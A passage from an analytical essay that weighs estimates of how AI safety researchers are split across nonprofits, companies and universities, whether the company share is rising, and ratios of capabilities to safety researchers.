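Nonprofits, frontier companies and universities can therefore each come first. The 42% for frontier companies overestimates their share of technical researchers, because the test applies Glass.ai's broad definition to them and McAleese's narrower one to everyone else. For instance, the test adds no one to a nonprofit's count for its security staff. It also combines a count from March 2026 with one from September 2025.

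Much smaller changes would alter the ranking. Another 119 academics would put the university figure above the nonprofits'. In Leech's model, with the illustrative values used earlier, short-term safety work would supply that many if it overlapped with long-term safety by just over 2%. The frontier companies would come first on their own if they had 255 technical researchers, about two-thirds of the people Glass.ai identified.

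The two kinds of company combined would have more researchers than nonprofits if the frontier companies had 182, about twice McAleese's figure. If field-building organisations are excluded, the frontier companies would need only 99, and adding the ten extra people a reader suggested for Google DeepMind would be enough to reach that number.

McAleese's table is therefore good evidence that nonprofits, universities and companies each employ a substantial share of safety researchers, but it doesn't reliably show which sector employs the most.

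### Which figures can be compared

A fair comparison with machine learning should use the same unit for both fields. The best available match for McAleese's FTEs is in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which summarizes research by economists who linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data. They tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

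This figure counts people with known employers, so it is more useful here than a share of papers or models. But it covers only the United States and is six years older than McAleese's second table. Publication records miss engineers who never publish, which would make the company share too low. They may also include company employees who published as students but no longer do research, which would make it too high.

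| Safety figure | Machine learning figure | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have 27% of FTEs | Companies employ 68% of AI researchers in US data, 2019 | Roughly: both describe working researchers, in different years and places |
| Companies have 27% of FTEs | Companies hire 63% of new AI PhDs in North America | With caution: the second figure covers only new graduates |
| Three companies have authors on at most 10% of safety papers at three conferences | All companies have authors on 38% of papers at ten conferences, 2020 | Poorly: the first figure leaves out most companies |
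| Ten companies have at most 3% of ETO's safety articles | All companies produce 11% of AI papers | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Nonprofits have 42% of FTEs | Nonprofits produce 5% of AI papers | No: people against papers |
| Companies have 27% of FTEs | Companies build 92% of notable models | No: people against models |

The large gap in the last comparison reflects spending on computing power more than numbers of researchers. Even among frontier companies, the number of notable models is a poor guide to the number of safety staff. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic with 7, while McAleese estimates that Anthropic has more than twice as many safety researchers as OpenAI.

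Neither of the paper comparisons can show whether companies are less involved in safety than in the rest of machine learning. A valid test would use the same rule to identify company authors on safety papers and on other papers from the same conferences. Someone could do this by repeating the 2026 conference post's search for company authors on the roughly 53,000 papers it did not classify as safety research, and including companies such as Meta and Microsoft in both groups.

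### Are nonprofits more prominent in safety?

Nonprofits almost certainly have a larger share of safety research than of machine learning as a whole. They account for 42% of the FTEs in McAleese's estimate, or 33% without the field-building organisations, but they hired at most about 4% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2024. These figures compare a whole workforce with new graduates, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it.

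Part of the gap comes from how McAleese searched, since a nonprofit with AI safety in its name and on its website is much easier to find than a professor with several interests. But the nonprofits' 254 FTEs would make up 4% of the field only if the field had about 6,350 FTEs, more than ten times McAleese's total.

In the least favourable case for nonprofits, which uses Glass.ai's company figure, adds 500 academics and excludes field-building organisations, they would have 13% of safety researchers. That is about the same as their share of American AI papers, but this again compares people with papers, and 13% is still three times their highest possible share of new PhDs. The claim would fail only under a definition of safety research broad enough to include thousands more academics, such as ETO's, which covers robustness, bias and self-driving cars.

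### Do companies have a smaller share of safety researchers?

The evidence that companies employ a smaller share of safety researchers than of machine learning researchers is weaker. The gap between the two shares, 27% and 68%, looks decisive, and using Glass.ai's figure of 373 raises the companies' share of safety researchers only to 50%. To reach 68% with the other sectors unchanged, companies would need about 940 technical safety researchers, nearly six times McAleese's figure.

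Much of the gap exists because nonprofits and government account for half of the safety total. In McAleese's table, companies have 163 of the 299 FTEs at companies and universities, or 55%. That is 13 percentage points below the Becker Friedman Institute's 68%, compared with 41 points when all sectors are counted. If the university count stayed the same, companies would reach 68% with 289 researchers, which is fewer than Glass.ai found at four companies. Safety researchers may therefore be less likely than other AI researchers to work at companies mainly because nonprofits offer an alternative, with the rest split between companies and universities in the usual proportions.

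Adding 500 unlisted academics to the count would widen the gap again, leaving companies with 20% of the safety researchers at companies and universities. This adjustment seems reasonable because many recent safety papers have no visible link to a safety organisation, but the number of full-time researchers behind those papers is unknown.

Product work could have the opposite effect. If 500 of the FTEs that Arb Research assigned to iterative alignment were company staff missing from McAleese's table, companies would have 60% of all safety FTEs. That is still below 68%, but a modest error in either figure could reverse the result.

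The claim is probably true of people who research safety, but it may well be false if it covers everyone who makes models behave acceptably, since many of them work for the companies that sell the models.

### Is the company share rising?

McAleese's tables show no clear rise in companies' share. Frontier companies' staff grew from 55 FTEs to 90, or about 18% a year, but the rest of the field grew faster, so their share of the total fell from 20% to 15%. Other companies nearly tripled their staff, largely because of Goodfire, so the share of all companies combined fell only from 29% to 27%.

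The fall in the three frontier companies' share may not be real either. McAleese's bounds for these companies in 2022 are wide, with DeepMind's running from 5 to 60 people. If the errors for the three companies were independent and everything else in the table was right, their share of the field in 2022 could have been between about 12% and 33%, a range that includes the 15% for 2025.

The 2022 table also missed 20 older groups that appear in the 2025 table. None is a frontier company, and all but one are universities, nonprofits or independents. If McAleese had included them in 2022 at their present size, frontier companies would have had 13% to 16% of the total, depending on how many of the groups' members were already counted under "Other". All companies together would have had 20% to 25%, so their share would have risen to 27% instead of falling. The groups were probably smaller in 2022,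 so this correction is likely to be too large.

The groups that McAleese dates to 2023 or later show where recent growth has occurred. Excluding the Prague group, which was already in his 2022 table, they have 238 FTEs: 126 at nonprofits, 53 at start-ups and other small companies, 51 in government, 5 at Meta and 3 at universities. Universities probably have so few because professors who turn to safety often bring an existing group with them. Frontier companies can also expand a safety team without creating a new row in the table. Among the 17 groups in both tables, the frontier companies' share rose from 33% to 38%, mostly because of Anthropic, whose 2022 figure McAleese considered unreliable.

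Glass.ai's count cannot be used as a third point in the series, because that would mean the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had roughly quadrupled in six months. Machine learning as a whole shifted towards companies between 2001 and 2019, but that is not evidence of a similar shift in safety research since 2022. The published figures do not show a rising company share, though one is possible, and companies may be hiring faster than outsiders can see.

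### Safety researchers and capabilities researchers

Estimates of the ratio of capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more capable, to safety researchers vary even more than the sector shares. Todd's 2022 estimate of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers gives a ratio of at least 1,000 to one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, also gives 100,000 capabilities researchers but counts 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300 to one.

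The post supports its figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers by saying that 30,000 people attended one conference, ICML. That is unusually high for ICML. Stanford HAI reports about 8,000 attendees in 2025 and says a spike in 2021 was probably due to the conference being online that year. Attendance is also a weak basis for counting capabilities researchers, because attendees include students, people who apply existing methods and some safety researchers.

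In a footnote to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese objected to Todd's figure because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward. He thought they almost certainly still outnumbered safety researchers. The 80,000 Hours career guide's figure of fewer than 10,000 is closer to his definition, and dividing it by his estimate of 604 safety researchers gives a ratio of at most 17 to one.

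His objection is a good one, because both sides of the ratio should be counted equally strictly. Todd counted only people in dedicated safety groups but included anyone who worked on AI capabilities. If the 100,000 includes a student who makes small improvements to an image classifier, the safety side should include a student who makes the same classifier harder to fool. ETO found that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. If papers reflect how people spend their time, that would give 2,000 safety researchers among 100,000, or about 49 other researchers for each one. Leading machine learning conferences in 2026 had about 11 other papers for every safety paper.

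CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts AI workers even more broadly and estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States work in AI development. It used software to find jobs that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, including fine-tuning and deploying them. There are about 860 of these workers for each of McAleese's 604 safety researchers, but this ratio understates safety's share of research because most of the workers are probably not researchers. McAleese's count also covers the whole world, not only the United States.

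Glass.ai's figures imply that frontier companies have about 28 other employees for each person in safety, but those employees include salespeople and lawyers. If all of the nearly 10,000 frontier researchers in the career guide worked at these companies, there would be up to 27 for each of Glass.ai's 373 safety staff, or about 110 for each of McAleese's 90. At most 17 to one is the best of these estimates for comparing frontier AI research with safety research overall, because it comes closest to counting both groups by the same standard. It is still rough, since neither group's figure comes from a staff list.

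The ratio of capabilities research to safety research may be rising. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. He inferred that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. However, OpenAI's total headcount is a poor measure of its research staff, because the company also hires many people to sell and support its products. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and safety research by 25%, the ratio would rise by about 26% in three years. If both grew by 30% a year, the ratio would stay the same.

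It is also hard to tell from a ratio whether there are enough safety researchers. Replying to another reader, McAleese argued that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major problem. He compared the field with technical projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he said had about 3,000 researchers. His figures for these projects are rough, because he got them from ChatGPT with web search. The reader answered that a few thousand might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many.
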